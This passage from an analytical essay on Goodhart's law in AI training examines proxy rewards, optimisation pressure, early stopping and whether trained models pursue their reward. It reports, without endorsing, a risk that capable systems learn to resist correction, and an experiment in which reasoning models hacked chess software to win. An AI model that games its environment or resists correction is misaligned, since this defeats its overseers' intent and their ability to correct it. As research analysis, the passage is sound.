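Marklund and colleagues show that even a very uninformative proxy can help a sufficiently constrained agent. They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, $P_0$, and let the agent choose a distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that for any positive number of bits $K$, however small, some proxy with at most $K$ bits of information and some $\lambda > 0$ give a higher true value than the contemporary baseline. The only condition is that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", because both too little and too much pressure waste the proxy.

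The proof uses a proxy equal to $c\,r^*$ plus independent noise, and a small enough $c$ makes the information as small as desired. When $\lambda$ first rises from zero, true value rises at a rate of $c$ times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If that variance is 0.04 and $c$ is 0.1, the rate is 0.004 per unit of $\lambda$, so the guaranteed improvement may be very small. The theorem also lets the designer choose a proxy with harmless errors, but a proxy that systematically scores worse policies higher can lower true value from the first step.

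In this model, limiting capability means keeping the agent close to unoptimised policies. Marklund and colleagues compare this with KL penalties and early stopping, which they interpret as limits on what the agent learns about its environment. Making a model smaller is a different intervention. In the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, the language model's size made little difference to when the proxy failed.

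A direct cap on capability applies no matter what is wrong with the score, but it also rules out some of the achievements that make capable systems attractive. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but an agent restricted to familiar methods may never find a cure.

### Does an unknown breaking point justify a limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a "principled limit" on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They hold that no formal objective can fully capture what a developer wants, and that training never satisfies even the formal objective exactly. Under strong optimisation, the resulting gap may cause serious harm. Since the developer cannot write down the true goal, nobody can know in advance when this will happen. The harm may be irreversible if a capable system also learns to resist correction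 because correction would interfere with its goals.

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues contradicts the general form of the premise about the breaking point. Given a correct bound on the angle, a developer can calculate a safe stopping point in advance. It is usually not the exact breaking point, but training only has to stop before the breaking point to be safe.

Maier and colleagues could reply that no developer knows the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, which is possible even if nobody can write the true goal as a formula. The library's specialists can judge which of two summaries is better without defining a good summary. But a sample of ordinary summaries can easily miss a rare flaw, so the estimated angle might be too small when accuracy matters most. The premise is therefore too strong for small, well-understood tasks but plausible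 for systems that act widely in the world.

Even there, it supports caution more than it supports any particular limit. If we know nothing about where optimisation becomes harmful, we can't know that any limit is low enough. Maier and colleagues propose stopping early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size, but a margin has to be measured from some estimate of where harm begins. Setting one would require the partial knowledge that the stopping rule and the quantiliser use, such as a bound on the proxy's error or a record of safe behaviour.

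They also describe severe Goodhart effects as a plausible default, because the gap between proxy and goal is unlikely to have light enough tails. This remains a conjecture. "Catastrophic Goodhart" tested real reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, but the tests could not rule out rare, large errors.

### Systems that do not seek the score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not what a trained system optimises for. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the computations that produced an output. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent or pursue the reward. A summariser rewarded for exact figures may acquire a habit of quoting figures, and keep that habit after the library replaces the grader. If so, theorems about perfect maximisers may be of little use in predicting the summariser's behaviour.

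Marklund and colleagues accept part of this, noting that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, so it is not explicitly maximising anything. Some researchers still worry that such a model may behave as if it were. Maier and colleagues go further than Turner in one respect, arguing that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly. They count this as an additional danger, because a developer who somehow wrote a safe objective could not rely on the model to follow it.

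The objection affects some results much more than others:

| Result | Does it need a system that maximises the score? |
|---|---|
| Many outputs share a score | No |
| A proxy and true reward are hackable | No, it only shows that a harmful switch exists |
| Omitted attributes fall to their minimum | Yes, or a process that keeps raising the score until it can go no higher |
| Bits needed to avoid catastrophe (Marklund and colleagues) | Yes, with complete knowledge of the environment |
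| Nearly correct proxies that guarantee the worst outcome (Cross and colleagues) | Yes, in the limit of unlimited optimisation |
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | No, but it needs a correct bound on the angle |
| Quantiliser's cost bound | No, but the system must follow the selection rule |
| Measured overoptimisation | No, researchers observed it in trained models |

Optimising a proxy can cause harm even if a high score is not the model's goal. The legal reasoning model became far less accurate as its proxy reward rose, and its training would have had that effect whatever goal the model had, if any. A developer can also search for high scores after training, for example by keeping the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts.

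There is some evidence of more deliberate pursuit. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, told to win against a chess program, often exploited flaws in the game's software when they judged they could not win legally. But that goal came from the prompt, so the experiment shows models pursuing a stated goal by unintended means, not pursuing the reward from their training. A more direct test would be to tell a trained model, without retraining it, that a new grader rewards something different, and see whether its behaviour changes to suit.
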